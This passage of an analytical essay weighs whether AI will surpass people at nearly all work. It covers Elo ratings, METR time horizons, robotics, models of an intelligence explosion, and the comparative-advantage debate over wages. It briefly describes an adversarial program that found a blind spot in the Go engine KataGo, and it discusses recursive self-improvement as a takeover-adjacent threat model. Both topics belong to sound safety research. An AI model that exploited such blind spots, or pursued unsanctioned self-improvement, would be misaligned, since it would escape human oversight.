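Lerchner (2026) argues in *The Abstraction Fallacy* that physical processes are continuous and don't come divided into symbols. Someone who experiences the world has to divide them, for instance by deciding that one range of voltages means 0 and another means 1. Lerchner concludes that running a program can't produce consciousness. This would limit AI's intelligence only if discovering a useful concept requires conscious experience, which is much easier to doubt.

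Research on chess provides some evidence against Lerchner's objection. Lisa Schut and colleagues (2025) looked inside AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself, for ideas that did not appear in human games. They showed examples to four leading grandmasters, who then did better at finding the program's moves in similar positions. So a program can find concepts that are new to experts and that they can learn. But people had given AlphaZero the board, the pieces and the rules. Lerchner's objection is about finding concepts in raw observations of the world, which is harder.

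The example of the pre-Newtonian model is also a little unfair, because it took thousands of people more than two centuries, with experiments along the way, to get from pre-Newtonian science to relativity. A fairer test would give a large group of AI systems instruments and time. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, has suggested a test with a much closer starting point. He asks whether an AI with only the information Einstein had in the early 1900s could arrive at general relativity, and in 2025 he said the answer was clearly no. The proofs of 2026 don't settle the matter, because mathematicians don't yet know whether those proofs contain new concepts.

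Genewein and colleagues point out that even if the barrier is real, it might limit each AI without limiting a large group of them. It would also do little to protect most jobs, because an accountant or a radiologist can have a successful career without inventing a concept.

### How much room was there in chess and Go?

Board games are the easiest place to see how far above the best humans a machine can get. Players measure their strength with Elo ratings, in which only the difference between two ratings matters. If one player's rating is D points lower than the other's, the weaker player's expected share of the points is:

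1 / (1 + 10^(D/400))

Magnus Carlsen reached the highest human chess rating ever, 2,882, in 2014. The best engines are rated around 3,600. At his peak, Carlsen could expect to score about 1.6 points in 100 games against an engine rated about 720 points above him. This is approximate, because engines get their ratings mostly by playing one another, and their scale may not match the human one.

Go had even more room above the best human players, although people had studied it for more than two thousand years. David Silver and colleagues (2017) at DeepMind gave a rating of 3,739 to the version of AlphaGo that had beaten the champion Lee Sedol by four games to one. Its successor AlphaGo Zero, which learned without studying any human games, reached 5,185. The formula predicts that the older version would win about one game in 4,100 against it.

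Other games leave machines much less room to surpass people. Any careful adult can play noughts and crosses perfectly. Marion Tinsley, the greatest draughts player, lost only a handful of serious games in about forty years. In 2007, Jonathan Schaeffer and colleagues proved that draughts ends in a draw if both sides play perfectly.

A program with a very high rating can also have a serious weakness. Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues (2023) trained a program to look for mistakes in KataGo, a Go program far stronger than any human. It found that KataGo often failed to defend when an opponent slowly surrounded a large ring of its stones. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur, learned this tactic and beat KataGo in 14 of 15 games. So a machine can be far better than people on average and still need a person to catch certain mistakes, at least until its makers fix them.

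Science, medicine and business probably have a lot of room above the human level too, since people in those fields regularly find better methods. Those higher levels may be harder to reach than in Go, which has fixed rules and a clear winner. AlphaGo Zero could play 4.9 million practice games in its first three days. No doctor or AI can treat that many patients in three days and find out how each would have done on a different drug. Programming and mathematics are more like Go, because a computer can often check the answer. In politics or bringing up children, people don't agree on what counts as a good result.

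### When more intelligence doesn't help

Some goals are out of reach however intelligent a machine becomes. A chess engine that starts without its queen will almost certainly lose to a grandmaster who has plenty of time. The engine is far better at chess, but it has no reliable way to win from that position.

Weather forecasting is similarly limited, because small errors in the starting measurements grow until they overwhelm the forecast. Fuqing Zhang and colleagues (2019) estimated that making those measurements ten times more accurate would extend useful day-to-day forecasts by up to five days. With the same thermometers and satellites, greater intelligence would improve forecasts less and less, because the data don't contain the information needed.

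Computation has other limits, although they are often less serious in practice than they sound. Perfect chess would require searching more positions than any computer could examine, as Genewein and colleagues point out, but engines play superbly without doing so. A delivery company that can't find the shortest route between 1,000 addresses can usually find one only a few per cent longer.

Time is a harder obstacle to overcome. Kelly uses the word "thinkism" for the belief that only a lack of intelligence holds back progress. He argues that physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would still need a particle collider, and that thinking cannot speed up a cell's metabolism. If a new drug takes one year to design and five years to test, a machine that designed it instantly would cut the total from six years to five. The machine could save far more time by choosing better drugs to test,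 since about nine in ten drugs that enter human trials fail.

These limits apply to people too, so people can't make up for what machines lack. A human forecaster, for example, can't overcome the limits of the data either. The limits do count against the route associated with Bostrom, because an AI can't gain a large advantage over us where there is little room above the human level. The economic route doesn't require a large advantage. A careful adult can play noughts and crosses as well as a perfect program, but the program doesn't need the adult's help.

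## Are machines on course to pass people at nearly everything?

Machines could far surpass human ability without breaking the laws of physics, but the breadth premise holds only if AI surpasses people in nearly all useful work. As of late 2026, AI is furthest ahead in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers. It does worse at tasks that require judgement, and worse still at manual tasks.

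### How long a task can AI complete?

The best-known measure of progress is the time horizon, and METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* sets out the method. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, hires people with about five years' experience in software, machine learning or cybersecurity and times them on a set of tasks. It gives each AI model the same tasks and fits a curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the time people took:

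chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

Here t is the time a person needs for the task, and b controls how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The model's 50% time horizon is h, the value of t at which the formula gives one half. If h is two hours and b is 1, the model has at least an 80% chance of success only on tasks that take people half an hour or less. The horizon measures how hard a task the model can do, and the model itself usually finishes several times faster than a person.

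In March 2025 the longest horizon was about an hour. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that by November 2026 public models had reached up to 27 hours on a new and harder set of tasks, and that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months, or increasing tenfold each year. In January METR (2026) had put the doubling time since 2019 at about 196 days, which is less than a fourfold increase each year. On coding and optimisation tasks, the newest models usually match or beat the skilled people METR tested.

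Even forecasters who follow these figures closely have underestimated them. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, guessed that the longest horizon would be 24 hours by the end of the year. Within weeks a new model had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, up from five, and Cotra called the forecast much too conservative in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026). The 12-hour estimate was very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures of AI capability, and attributed it to models that reason at length before answering.

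The trend is more reliable than any single horizon. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reworked the calculation to allow for uncertainty about how long people take to complete the tasks. The doubling time never changed by more than 10%, but a systematic error in the human times could make every horizon too high or too low by a factor of 2.3. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

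A long horizon also doesn't mean that AI can do a whole job. METR compares its human testers to new hires or freelancers because they don't know the project, and an employee who already knows the code would be much faster. The tasks are tidier than most work, with clear instructions and automatic scoring. AI does substantially worse when people judge its work as a whole.

### Judgement and everyday research

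In November METR also tested models on tasks with no automatic score. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These are only two tasks, and models are improving on hard-to-score work too, but the results fit how companies train them. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts, works best when a program can tell at once whether an attempt succeeded, and it takes much longer to tell whether a new line of research was worth starting.

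OpenAI's own figures are mixed as well. In September the company reported that it had an automated "research intern", which can carry out well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the priorities and decide which results to pursue (OpenAI, *Research acceleration*, 2026). Two months later the company reported that its agents completed 46% of two- to four-hour research tasks without help, but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks involving inference, the running of trained models (Udinmwen, *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, 2026).

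The technology writer Ramez Naam thinks figures like these undermine the famous trend line. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) estimated time horizons from models' benchmark scores and compared them with the horizons that OpenAI and Google measured on internal work. At an 80% success rate, the estimates were 33 times OpenAI's figure for the same models and 41 times Google's. For the best model available on 1 September, the benchmark trend implied a horizon of 26.7 hours, while OpenAI's central figure was about 12 minutes, less than a hundredth as long.

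Naam discusses the objection that part of the gap may come from tasks that nobody could have completed as written. METR's human times come mostly from successful attempts, so fewer of its tasks have this problem. But it is hard to attribute such a large gap entirely to impossible tasks, and the messy tasks matter more for judging whether AI can replace a researcher. Naam also found that between June and October, OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly than the trend predicted, although four months is a short period for measuring growth.

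### Easy questions that AI still gets wrong

A model can prove a famous theorem and still miscount the mugs in a photograph. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) collects 544 questions that most people can answer without special knowledge. One requires counting the coffee mugs at the front of a picture that have no steam rising from them, and another requires naming the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. The questions come in groups of four close variants, so the researchers at Google could test whether a model that answered one correctly would also answer the other three correctly.

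The five best models got 96% to 98% of answers right on a single try. When a model had to be right on every variant and every repeated try, the average for those five fell to 85.8%. Weaker models' scores fell much further. Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of all wrong answers, and extra time to reason helped far less with visual perception than with text.

The scores exaggerate how often models fail at easy questions in general, because Kelly and colleagues kept only starting questions that at least one of five models had got wrong at least once in four attempts. But even occasional failures matter for obsolescence. If a warehouse's software misreads one label in fifty and a person catches the mistake, that person still improves the result.

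### Robots

The breadth premise covers plumbing, nursing and cooking as well as desk work. Moravec pointed out in *Mind Children* (1988) that it is fairly easy to give a computer adult skill at draughts or intelligence tests, but very hard to give it a one-year-old's ability to see and move. His explanation was that evolution had hundreds of millions of years to refine perception and movement, and much less time to work on abstract reasoning. The mistakes in Google's exam fit this pattern.

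Driving is the physical skill at which machines have come furthest. Kristofer Kusano and colleagues (2025), most of them at the driverless taxi company Waymo, compared 56.7 million miles of its driving with human driving in the same cities. Waymo's cars had about 85% fewer crashes that caused serious injuries. But the cars drove only in areas the company had mapped, and remote staff could advise them in confusing situations.

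Machines have more trouble matching people at manual work. Factories had about 4.7 million industrial robots in 2024, according to the International Federation of Robotics, but most of them repeat set movements in places that engineers have arranged around them. Newer robots are more flexible. In 2025 the company Figure said that its human-shaped robots had loaded more than 90,000 metal parts at a BMW car plant in about 1,250 hours of running time. The same year, researchers at the company Physical Intelligence trained a robot on data that included recordings from about 100 homes, then had it tidy kitchens and bedrooms in homes it had never seen. It often succeeded, but it sometimes couldn't open drawers with unfamiliar handles, which people rarely find difficult.

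Language models learned from text that people had written, but no comparable record exists of what hands feel when they fold a sheet or turn a stiff tap. Robots have to collect much of that experience themselves or get it from simulations, which model hard objects better than cloth and skin. Genewein and colleagues leave robotics out of their forecasts, so even if they are right about mental work, the breadth premise needs separate support for physical work.

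### How an intelligence explosion is supposed to work

AI might close these gaps quickly if it took over AI research. That would start the loop Good described, in which each machine designs a better one. But Good's argument doesn't establish how big each improvement would be or how long it would take.

Bostrom's 2014 book turns the loop into a ratio:

rate of improvement = optimisation power / recalcitrance

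Optimisation power is the skilled effort put into making the system more intelligent, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. If a laboratory doubles its effort just as the remaining improvements become twice as hard, progress continues at the same speed. Bostrom expects the system to reach what he calls the crossover, when it starts to contribute most of the effort itself. After that, every gain in its intelligence adds to the effort. Progress then accelerates unless recalcitrance rises at least as fast, and Bostrom suggests recalcitrance may be low at first, since a machine could read a whole library or move to more computers.

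Chalmers's version shows more clearly where the argument could fail. He argues that human-level AI is possible because brains are physical systems that engineers could in principle copy, and because evolution has already produced intelligence without foresight. Whether AI could then surpass the cleverest human depends on how people build the first human-level AI. Engineers who copied a brain neuron by neuron might have no idea how to improve the copy. If they trained a program instead, they could train a larger one. Chalmers calls this an extendible method, and today's AI is built with one.

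The last step, to superintelligence, requires each gain in intelligence to bring a proportionate gain in the ability to design intelligent systems. If every machine can build a successor 10% more intelligent than itself, then after 50 generations the machines are about 117 times as intelligent as the first. But if the gains halve, to 10%, 5%, 2.5% and so on, no machine is ever more than about 21% more intelligent than the first. Chalmers also allows for "defeaters", such as a disaster or a decision not to build the next machine.

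AI has begun to help improve AI, with people still involved in the work. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, summarises a METR study of Anthropic (RSI is recursive self-improvement, the name for this loop). The study found that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI's contribution to research probably explained most of the increase. It found no bottleneck that would stop further acceleration. Outsiders can't check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, as METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses.

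### The equations

The philosopher Toby Ord examines the mathematics of the loop (Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*). Economists often model it with one equation:

dA/dt = kA^r

A is the AI's capability, dA/dt is how fast it is rising, and k sets the overall pace. The exponent r measures how strongly present capability speeds up further improvement. If r is below 1, growth is slower than exponential. If r is exactly 1, growth is exponential, so capability doubles at regular intervals. Above 1 the doublings come faster and faster, and at a definite date the equation gives an infinite value, which mathematicians call a singularity. Starting from A = 1, with k = 1 per year, capability grows like this:

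| | After 0.5 years | After 0.9 years | After 0.99 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| **r = 1/2** | 1.56 | 2.10 | 2.24 |
| **r = 1** | 1.65 | 2.46 | 2.69 |
| **r = 2** | 2 | 10 | 100 |

In the last row, A becomes infinite after exactly one year.

Whether r exceeds 1 depends on two opposing effects. Let A now stand for the efficiency of AI systems that are as good as people at research, and keep the number of computers fixed. Doubling A then doubles the number of AI researchers the computers can run. Twice as many researchers get less than twice as much done, because they duplicate one another's work, so their output rises with the power λ, which is at most 1. Meanwhile the best ideas get used up, at a rate β. Together they give:

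r = 1 + λ − β

With λ = 0.6 and β = 0.5, r is 1.1 and the model explodes, but if β is 0.8, r falls to 0.8 and the model doesn't explode. No one can measure λ or β precisely enough to rely on such a small difference.

Ord's main addition is the generation time, the time it takes to go round the loop once. The equation above treats improvement as continuous, but in practice engineers have to design, train and test each new system before it can help with the next. If every round takes a year and adds A² to A, capability goes 1, 2, 6, 42, 1,806. This growth is very fast, but capability stays finite however many years pass. A singularity requires infinitely many rounds in a finite time, so the length of a round must shrink towards zero quickly enough to keep the total time finite.

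Ray Solomonoff described a case of this in 1985. Suppose AI researchers take 24 months to double the speed of computers. With the faster computers, they need only 12 months for the next doubling, then 6, then 3, and so on, so computing speed becomes infinite after 48 months. Now suppose that each doubling takes at least a month because factories need time to make the chips. After 46.5 months, speed has doubled five times and computers are 32 times as fast, and from then on speed doubles once a month. There is no singularity at month 48, but a year after the limit takes hold, computers are about 131,000 times as fast as at the start.

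Ord expects, roughly, that growth will speed up as AI replaces slow human work, settle into a faster exponential once the rounds of improvement can get no shorter, and finally level off. Even a tenfold speed-up with no explosion would fit a decade of progress into each year.

It is also unclear what A should measure. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that AI has no equivalent of degrees Celsius, where each extra unit means the same amount of extra heat. Time horizons don't solve this problem, because a model could have an infinite horizon, meaning it never failed at any task of the kind METR sets, and still be worse than people at learning on the job.

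### Thorstad's objections

In *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad argues that Bostrom's and Chalmers's cases for a singularity depend on growth accelerating for a long time. He argues that such growth is rare enough to require strong evidence, which he thinks neither has supplied.

One of Thorstad's reasons is that ideas get harder to find, as they did for the makers of computer chips. Another is that a process can go only as fast as its slowest part allows. If AI did 90% of the work of research a hundred times faster and the other 10% took as long as before, research overall would be only about nine times faster. He adds that chips, electricity and money are limited, and cites evidence that exponential increases in computing power have brought only roughly linear improvement in fields such as chess.

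Thorstad then turns to the positive arguments. Chalmers observes that Turing's greater design ability let him design a computer, when an average person would have designed nothing important. Thorstad replies that one such example doesn't show whether the hundredth improvement will be as productive as the first. He makes a similar point about Bostrom, whose reasons for expecting low recalcitrance mostly concern the early stages of improvement.

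The chess example is the weakest of these objections because it depends on the choice of scale. Ord points out that Elo ratings are logarithmic. A player who gains 400 points has ten times the odds of beating the same opponent, so it is equally correct to describe the same progress as a steady rise in rating or an exponential rise in the odds of winning.

Progress could accelerate even as ideas get harder to find, because in an AI loop each improvement would also supply more researchers. This happens if the gain from extra researchers (λ) is greater than the rate at which ideas get harder (β). Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson (2025) reviewed attempts to measure these returns in several kinds of software, and some of the estimates were high enough for progress to accelerate. But the estimates come from human research, so they may not hold when machines do the work.

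The objection about slow parts is stronger. An AI researcher with a new idea still needs computers to test it, and adding researchers doesn't add computers. Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu (2025) used data from leading AI companies to study whether extra researchers can make up for a shortage of computing power, and got opposite answers from two versions of their model. Thorstad's case therefore gives good reason to doubt a very long explosion, but it is a much weaker argument against machines passing people, because that might take only a few more rounds.

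### What could slow AI down?

Genewein and colleagues discuss several possible bottlenecks and leave it open how serious each will be.

AI companies may run out of good human writing to train models on. Models can also learn from their own attempts at tasks, in simulations or in the real world, which may replace the missing text fairly smoothly. This works best where it is possible to tell a good attempt from a bad one, so it may widen the gap between models' ability in mathematics and their judgement.

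**Resources.** Each year, computing per dollar grows about 1.5-fold, spending on hardware grows about 2.5-fold, and better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given result about threefold. Together, these multiply effective computing by 11.25 a year, which Genewein and colleagues round down to ten. Spending can't keep growing at that rate, because it would increase more than 9,000-fold in ten years. If it started in the hundreds of billions of dollars, it would exceed the output of the world economy many times over. If spending stopped growing, the other two factors would still multiply effective computing by 4.5 a year.

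**Harder research.** Most gains in algorithms have come from many small changes rather than a few breakthroughs like the transformer, the design behind today's language models. That makes automating the research more promising, because AI agents can already run many small experiments. It would be less promising if the next advance needed an entirely new design.

A laboratory has to know whether a change made its model better. METR's older tasks became unreliable for measuring time horizons above 16 hours, and harder tasks take longer to write and cost more to test on people. If it takes months of use to tell how good a system is, each generation will take at least that long.

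**Deliberate slowdown.** Governments or companies could limit how much AI capability may rise in a month, or require a pause at certain levels. OpenAI, which aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, says that building one does not mean it should pursue rapid self-improvement (OpenAI). A company that holds back may fall behind one that doesn't, so such limits would probably need agreement among rivals. They would also have to last, because the breadth premise has no deadline and a two-year pause would delay the outcome by only about two years.

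### What forecasters expect

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel shortened his forecast for superintelligence in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (13 November 2026). Earlier that year he would have put it at least most of a decade away. He now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030, largely because it improved so fast at mathematics.

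Two weeks later, in a debate that Patel published as *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, the researcher Ege Erdil gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. His median estimate for full automation was 2040. The two disagree on dates, but both expect full automation within the working life of someone now aged 30.

Answers also depend heavily on how the question is worded. Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in 2023. As a group, the researchers gave a 50% chance that machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047. They gave the same chance for every occupation by 2116, although an occupation is little more than a collection of tasks. The survey predates the rapid progress of 2025 and 2026, so the dates are probably too late. But the 69-year gap between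 them is a reason not to trust anyone's exact figure, including recent ones.

### Does obsolescence require an explosion?

Steady progress, without any acceleration, would be enough for machines to pass people at nearly everything if it reached every kind of work. A full-time employee works about 2,000 hours a year. If time horizons kept doubling every 3.6 months from 27 hours, they would pass 2,000 hours in a little under two years. At the older rate of one doubling every 196 days, they would take about three years and four months.

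An intelligence explosion matters more to the route associated with Bostrom than to the economic route, because it could put one system far ahead of everyone before people had time to respond. On the economic route, machines only have to catch up with ordinary workers. If they did so in 2045 instead of 2030, people would have longer to prepare, but the outcome would be the same.

People could stay useful if AI progress never reaches some kinds of work, or reaches them very late. The horizon could keep doubling for years on tasks with checkable answers while models remain poor at deciding which project to start. Even explosive progress in software might not help much with physical work. Programs can be copied quickly, but making a million robots first requires building factories and producing motors and batteries.

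## Would people still find paid work if machines were better at all of it?

Even if machines became better than people at every kind of work, people might still have something useful to do. A machine can't do two jobs at once, so a person who takes over one frees the machine to do more of the other. Economists call this comparative advantage, and many rely on it to argue that people will keep their jobs. It is a good argument that people could find work, but a much weaker argument that the work would pay enough to live on.

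### Why the slower worker should cook

Suppose that in an hour a machine can write 100 reports or cook 100 meals, while a person can write one report or cook ten meals. The machine is better at both, which economists call an absolute advantage. Comparative advantage depends on what each gives up to do a task. The machine gives up one report for every meal it cooks. The person gives up only a tenth of a report per meal, so the person has the comparative advantage in cooking.

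Suppose a company has one hour each from the person and the machine, and needs 50 meals. If the person writes, the machine spends half the hour cooking and half writing, and the company gets 51 reports. If the person cooks ten of the meals, the machine cooks the other 40 in 24 minutes and writes 60 reports in the time left. The person's ten meals save the machine six minutes, enough time to write ten reports.

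However good the machine becomes, it can't have a comparative advantage in both jobs, because being relatively better at one means being relatively worse at the other. *Learning (more) from horse employment history* quotes Joel Mokyr and colleagues, who therefore call it "nonsensical" to predict that computers will have an absolute and a comparative advantage in everything. That is true by definition, but it doesn't show how much people would be paid. David Ricardo, who gave the theory of comparative advantage its classic form in 1817, later warned that machinery could be "injurious to the labouring class". *AGI Will Not Make Labor Worthless* (Tabarrok, 2025) opens with this warning, though the essay is optimistic about wages.

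### The most a person could earn

If the company can rent more machine time, it won't pay a person more for ten meals than a machine would cost for the same ten. A machine cooks them in a tenth of an hour, so:

highest hourly wage = 0.1 × price of a machine-hour

If machine time costs $500 an hour, the person can earn up to $50 an hour. If that falls to $1, the person can earn at most 10 cents an hour, even though they cook as well as before.

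Zhu (2026), in *Who Prices Cognitive Labor in the Age of Agents?*, derives the same limit for office work. The most a person can earn per hour is the hourly rental price of a computer chip multiplied by the number of chip-hours needed to replace an hour of human work. If a chip rents for $2 an hour and one chip-hour replaces one human hour, the limit is $2 an hour. Varying the assumptions gives limits of $1 to $10 an hour for work that needs a leading AI model, and 5 to 20 cents an hour for work that a small model can do. Zhu offers these figures as illustrations, and they apply only to tasks that AI can take over completely.

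The US health department puts the poverty line for someone living alone at $15,960 a year, or $7.98 an hour over 2,000 hours of work (HHS, 2026). The cook in the example can earn that much only if an hour of machine time costs at least $80. If it costs $1, the cook would earn $200 for a full year's work.

Cheaper machines would also make many things cheaper to buy, however. If machine time were the only cost of a meal, a meal would sell for a hundredth of the price of a machine-hour, and an hour's pay would always buy ten meals. The trouble comes from costs that don't fall with the price of machines. Suppose each meal also needs $1 of ingredients, because growing food takes land and energy:

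| Price of a machine-hour | Highest hourly wage | Price of a meal | Meals an hour's pay can buy |
|---|---|---|---|
| $500 | $50 | $6.00 | 8.3 |
| $80 | $8 | $1.80 | 4.4 |
| $10 | $1 | $1.10 | 0.9 |
| $1 | $0.10 | $1.01 | 0.1 |

In the last row, the cook must work about ten hours to buy one meal. The meal would take even longer to earn if data centre owners bid up the price of the farmland.

### Noah Smith's case for well-paid work

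The best-known optimistic argument comes from the economics blogger Noah Smith, in *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* (2024). Smith accepts that AI may become better than people at everything, but argues that computing power will always be limited and that people don't need any to do their work. He borrows a textbook example of a venture capitalist who types faster than any secretary but hires one anyway, because an hour spent on deals is worth more than an hour of typing.

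Smith then imagines that some amount of computing could produce $1,000 of value as a doctor or $2,000 as an electrical engineer, while a human doctor would produce $200 in the same appointment. Using the computing for medicine would give up $2,000 of engineering to gain $1,000 of medicine, so society does better if the human sees the patient. Smith adds that a society made rich by AI might happily pay a great deal for the appointment. He thinks this would still hold if AI became more abundant, because extra wealth creates extra demand for AI and keeps its time valuable.

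Some evidence suggests that better AI makes computing more valuable. In *Why compute might get 10x more expensive*, Dwarkesh Patel calculates that if one H100 chip could run a software engineer as good as a human, it should rent for over $250,000 a year at current salaries, or 15 times the going rate. That is about $29 an hour if the chip runs all year, and Zhu's $2 limit would rise to the same amount. Computing is also scarce compared with the human workforce. *Compute as People*, a rough and undated estimate, finds that existing chips could replace only about 1% of the world's knowledge workers even if AI could do all their tasks.

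But the venture capitalist hires a secretary because there is only one of him. If the firm could cheaply make a copy of him, it would give the typing to the copy. The doctor example has the same problem. The doctor's pay depends on the least valuable job that still gets computing time, because that job sets the price of additional computing time. Suppose companies build enough computers to do all the engineering worth $2,000, and then every other job worth more than $50. The computing for an AI appointment then costs $50, and a human appointment worth a fifth as much as the AI one can't sell for more than $10. Smith's conclusion therefore depends on demand for AI growing at least as fast as the supply of computers.

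In Garicano's (2025) model, from *The Economics of Superabundant AI*, people less capable than AI become redundant only if three things are true at once: AI can work without any human involvement, there is more computing power than tasks to use it on, and creating new tasks costs too much to be worthwhile. If a task's result is worth $100 and it costs $60 to specify the task and check the answer, firms will keep creating such tasks, and computing will be worth up to $40 per task. This keeps wages above zero, but they could still be as low as 10 cents an hour.

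### Matthew Barnett's reply to the optimists

Matthew Barnett makes the pessimistic case in Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* (2025). He points out that anyone can find a job by accepting a low enough wage, and that comparative advantage is consistent with a wage too low to buy food.

Barnett expects that companies could add AI workers much faster than they could build factories and railways for them to use. Pay would then fall, as it would in a restaurant that kept hiring cooks but had only ten stoves, because each extra cook would add less than the one before. New technology could raise pay again, perhaps for many years. But technology can't improve forever, and Barnett expects land and energy to become the main limits eventually.

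In the past, wages had a floor because people who couldn't afford food died or had fewer children, and the resulting shortage of workers pushed pay back up. If AI can replace people completely, the floor becomes the cost of running an AI. Barnett guesses there is about a one in three chance that wages will fall below subsistence within 20 years, and a two in three chance within 100, but these figures don't come from the model.

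Maxwell Tabarrok's main objection, in *What about the horses* (February 2025), was that Barnett treats AI as a perfect substitute for people, which would require it to be better by the same factor at every job. If a machine is worth 1,000 programmers but only two economists, people can still specialise in economics. This is correct, but it doesn't remove the limit on wages. The machine in the worked example isn't a perfect substitute either, since it is 100 times better at reports and only ten times better at meals, and the cook still earns no more than a tenth of the machine's price. Tabarrok also allows that automation could cut the price of what people make by more than their output rises.

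Commenters on Tabarrok's post raised a different problem. One estimated that it takes about 20 years and $300,000 to produce a human worker, but 20 minutes to start another copy of an AI. Another pointed out that a human body needs about 100 watts, which acts like a minimum wage, and asked what would happen if a better worker needed only 10 watts.

The two sides have since moved closer together. When Smith reposted *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* in 2026, he stressed that he had claimed only that well-paid work was possible, and said the real economic danger was that AI would "gobble up all the land and energy". He now favours some legal limit on the resources data centres can use. Barnett still expects wages to collapse once machines can do everything, but *Life after work* (Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, 2025) argues that most people would be much better off anyway because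 they would have other income.

I think Barnett has the stronger argument about wages. Computing will always be limited, as Smith says, but it can still be cheap. If the price of machine time fell as fast as computing per dollar now grows, about 1.5-fold a year, a $500 machine-hour would cost less than $80 within five years. Smith expects growing demand to keep AI's time valuable, and Patel's figures suggest that it could for a while, but high prices also give companies a reason to build more chips.

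### What comparative advantage guarantees

By the theorem of comparative advantage, two producers who differ in what they give up to make each product can both do better by specialising and trading than by working separately. *Why I'm Worried About Job Loss + Thoughts on Comparative Advantage* points out that the theorem doesn't determine how many jobs there will be or who gets most of the gain. *On comparative advantage and AGI* adds that no economic law guarantees that jobs will pay above any particular threshold.

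"Working separately" is also a better option for people who own land. Whatever machines cost, a cook who owns a farm can feed herself from it, unlike one who rents a flat in a city. In *We Won't be Missed* (2025), the economist Pascual Restrepo imagines a group of workers who set up a zone without AI and produce everything as they did before. If computing and human skill were the only scarce resources, the group could always earn its old income this way, so AI could not reduce people's total wages. But the zone also needs land and energy, and competing for them with businesses that use AI could lower its income. Restrepo thinks this danger is limited, partly because AI would help to expand the supply of both.

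The theorem also assumes that working together takes no extra time or effort. In the worked example, the person saves the machine six minutes an hour. If the machine has to spend those six minutes giving instructions and checking the food, the person adds nothing, whatever machine time costs. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (2026) proves that in jobs made up of several steps, it can be cheaper to let AI do a step even if a person has the comparative advantage at it, depending on who does the steps before and after.

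### Why it didn't save the horses

Leontief's comparison between workers and horses is the standard reply to the optimists, but the early history of horses is encouraging. A horse could pull about 50 times as much on a canal as on a road, but cheaper transport led people to move far more goods, and demand for horses held up. Railways then destroyed the long-distance coach trade. The number of daily coaches between Liverpool and Manchester fell from 29 in early 1830 to one by 1833. But passengers and goods still had to get to and from the station, and *Learning (more) from horse employment history* reports that the number of horses working in English transport quadrupled between 1851 and 1901.

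In the United States, the number of horses and mules grew sixfold between 1840 and 1900, to more than 21 million, according to Brynjolfsson and McAfee, in *Labor in the Second Machine Age*. Then engines became good enough to replace them at nearly everything. Csorba (1959), in *The Use of Horses and Mules on Farms*, gives the numbers on American farms:

| Year | Horses and mules |
|---|---|
| 1920 | almost 26 million |
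| 1940 | 14.5 million |
| 1950 | 7.8 million |
| 1958 | 3.3 million |

Horses had a comparative advantage throughout. *Learning (more) from horse employment history* illustrates this with a horse that can plough one acre a day or haul five ton-miles (a ton-mile is one ton carried one mile). A tractor can plough five acres or haul 50 ton-miles. By ploughing an acre, the horse frees a fifth of the tractor's day, enough to haul ten ton-miles. But if that hauling earns less than the horse costs to keep, the farmer is better off without the horse.

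Cheaper feed wasn't enough to keep horses in use. The price of hay fell by half between 1910 and 1930, but horses also needed stables, land and the farmer's time. American farmers used about 93 million acres to feed horses and mules in 1915 and only 5 million by 1960, which freed the rest for other uses.

Leontief (1979), in *Is Technological Unemployment Inevitable?*, noticed that the usual measure of productivity would have hidden the replacement of farm horses. If the harvest stays steady while the number of horses falls each year, output per horse rises. Rising output per worker is therefore poor evidence that workers' jobs are safe.

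Leontief's fears for people have not come true. US unemployment passed 10% in 1982, then fell and generally stayed well below that level. But this record doesn't prove him wrong, because horses also remained in demand through decades of new machinery before a general substitute arrived.

The economist Brian Albrecht argues in Economic Forces' *You are not a horse* (2026) that people would be replaced as horses were only if no spending reached a human worker at any point in the supply chain. He calculates that if 15% of spending went on things like elder care and live performance, and workers received 30% of that, labour would still get 4.5% of all income. But even horses didn't meet this test, since millions were still on farms in 1958. And if workers' share of income fell from 60% to 4.5%, the economy would have to grow more than thirteenfold to keep their total pay the same.

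### How people differ from horses

Some differences between people and horses protect people, though not all of those protect wages. Tabarrok argues that people can use new technology, whereas a horse can't drive a tractor. Being able to use new technology helps only if it narrows the gap between people and machines. If a better kitchen tripled a cook's output to 30 meals an hour while the machine still made 100, the highest wage the cook could earn would also triple. If the machine's output tripled too, that wage limit wouldn't change.

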